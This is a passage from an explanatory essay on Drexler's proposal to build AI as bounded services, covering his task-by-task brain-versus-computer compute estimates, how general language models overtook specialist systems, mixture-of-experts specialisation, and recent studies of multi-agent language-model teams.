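Alexander raises a related doubt about whether reasoning is possible without an agent. When people reason, they decide what to look at, which books to read and whom to ask. In the bakery example, a good investigator would go next door and ask about the flour. A service that can decide to do this has some of the independence that Drexler wanted to avoid, although it could still stop once it had explained what happened to the bread.

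### Comparing a computer with a brain, task by task

Drexler also used separate tasks to estimate how large a computer would have to be to match the brain. He took a task that machines already did about as well as people, and compared the share of a computer it used with the share of the brain's activity a similar task would use. He did this without estimating how many calculations a nerve cell performs.

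His reference was a machine that performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second (1 PFLOP/s), which cost about $150,000 in 2017. Recognising ten images per second takes about 10¹⁰ operations per second, so it uses 10¹⁰/10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁵ of the machine. The visual cortex is more than a tenth of the brain. If the equivalent work uses 1% of the visual cortex, it takes about 10⁻³ of the brain's activity. The machine then has

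10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵ = 100

times the capacity of the brain. He did the same for two other tasks.

| Task | Share of the machine | Assumed share of brain activity | Machine's capacity relative to a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ten images per second | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 |
| Transcribing speech as fast as people talk | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 |

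The third column is a judgement, unlike the measurements in the second. For images, Drexler thought it hard to defend any share above 10⁻¹ or below 10⁻³. With a share of 10⁻¹, the same calculation gives 10,000 instead of 100.

Whether the brain has such a share at all matters more than the range. Drexler concedes that even low-level vision is intertwined with attention and with feedback from higher levels. Yudkowsky notes that in cats, roughly ten times as many fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay that feeds it as run from the relay to the cortex.

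Suppose some part of the brain uses ten units of activity. Two serve only to recognise objects, three only to guide the hand, and five serve both. A brain that only recognised objects would need seven units, or 70% of the total. Adding recognition to a brain that already guided the hand would take only two more, or 20%. Neither figure is the true measure of how much activity recognition needs. If nine units were shared and each task had half a unit of its own, the figures would be 95% and 5%.

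Even a 19-fold difference wouldn't cancel out a ratio of 100, so the estimate still roughly supports the claim that computers are powerful enough. But it can't show how much computing a general intelligence made of services would need. In the first example, separate systems for recognising and guiding would use 7 + 8 = 15 units, while the brain uses ten, and they would also have to exchange messages. If Drexler's ratios are about right, builders have enough computing power to cover these extra demands. However, his method leaves out the computing needed to make the parts work together, which critics of modules expect to be large.

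Language models allow a check that doesn't depend on dividing up the brain. DeepSeek-V3, a broadly capable model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight and ten tokens per second, which is faster than most people speak, it needs about 7.4 × 10¹¹ operations per second, less than a thousandth of the capacity of Drexler's machine. The full set of weights would not have fitted in the memory of that machine's processors, and newer models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. DeepSeek-V3 can't do everything a person can, but the figure supports Drexler's view that computing power would not be the main obstacle.

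### What became of the specialists

Drexler saw no compelling advantage in training one system on radically different tasks, and found it hard to imagine what such a system would be like. A month after he published, OpenAI presented GPT-2, and general language models have since taken over many jobs that once needed specialised systems. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind entered two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. They solved four of the six problems, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025 a version of the general model Gemini read the problems in English and solved five within the contestants' time limit. Google had given this version extra training in mathematics, so specialisation still helped, but it took the form of further training for a general model.

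Drexler revisited his proposal in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He admitted that he hadn't expected language models to develop as they had. He had argued that a single general agent would be much harder to build than a set of services. He now thought language models weakened this argument considerably, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he still saw no good reason to build a powerful single agent, and he thought his account of AI development fitted the facts quite well. Developers adapt the same general model to translation, programming and medical questions, so in his view general ability makes specialised services easier to provide.

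That is a fair description of the market, but it changes what we can learn about modules from the proposal. If one network that translates, programs and gives medical advice counts as three services, then no discovery about how networks are built could count against the proposal. Drexler had always distinguished a service from the system that provides it. On this reading, he was mainly recommending that people give AI systems limited jobs and keep control of how the jobs fit together. People can follow this advice whether or not general intelligence can be built from separate parts.

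Part of Drexler's proposal matches how some household robots work. He expected capable systems to coordinate several models, and in these robots a language model plans while other software moves the arm.

Drexler also had evidence that specialised parts can form without anyone designing them. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google trained a translation system with a mixture of experts, the design that Shukor and colleagues later tried with pictures and text. Its thousands of experts were all built alike, but during training they came to handle different things. One specialised in words to do with speed. Drexler concluded that even a task that seems indivisible, such as translating a sentence, has parts, and that a network will learn to separate them.

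Many large language models now use this design, but their experts don't much resemble services. In 2024 the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model and found no clear difference between the experts used for biology, philosophy and papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The choice of expert depended more on grammar and layout. In 2025 a team working on Alibaba's Qwen models traced part of this lack of specialisation to a common training rule that makes experts share the work equally within each small batch of text. A batch might contain only computer code, so every expert had to learn some code. Balancing the work over a much larger amount of text allowed experts to specialise by subject, and the models improved.

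Networks learn to divide labour among experts, and they benefit from it, but the experts train together and pass their results to one another at every layer. An expert that specialises in words about speed, for example, couldn't be sold as a service on its own. These networks are good evidence that a general system can have specialised parts, but not that engineers could build those parts separately and join them afterwards.

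### Teams of agents

Since 2025 many developers have divided work among several copies of a language model. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one model plans a search, assigns parts of it to other models working at the same time, and combines their findings. On the company's own test, the team did 90% better than a single agent using the same model as the team's leader. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock index. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched them one at a time and failed.

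But the team also used far more computation. Anthropic reported that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. On another test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. So some of the team's lead may have come from doing more work, though dividing the search is also a practical way to do more work in a given time.

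Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task, giving them all the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

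In the financial task, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. In the planning task, each step uses up materials, which changes what can be done next. Simon's idea of weakly interacting parts would predict this difference. The difference also fits Fodor's argument, because an agent that receives only a summary of the earlier steps may lack a detail that turns out to matter. Anthropic advised against using teams of agents for work in which all the agents need the same information, and said this includes most programming.

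Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little, or did harm, when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of a task. If that holds for newer models, teams will be worth using on fewer of today's tasks as models improve, though developers may also turn to harder tasks.

Every member of these teams is a general language model, so the experiments have the same limitation as Drexler's example of the company. They measure how much performance is lost when a job is divided among general reasoners. A team of narrow systems would presumably do worse on tasks that required knowledge none of them had.

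The study did support one of Drexler's arguments for safety, that checking agents' work reduces errors. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, errors rose to about 17 times the level of a single agent. When a coordinator reviewed the agents' work, errors were still about four times that level.
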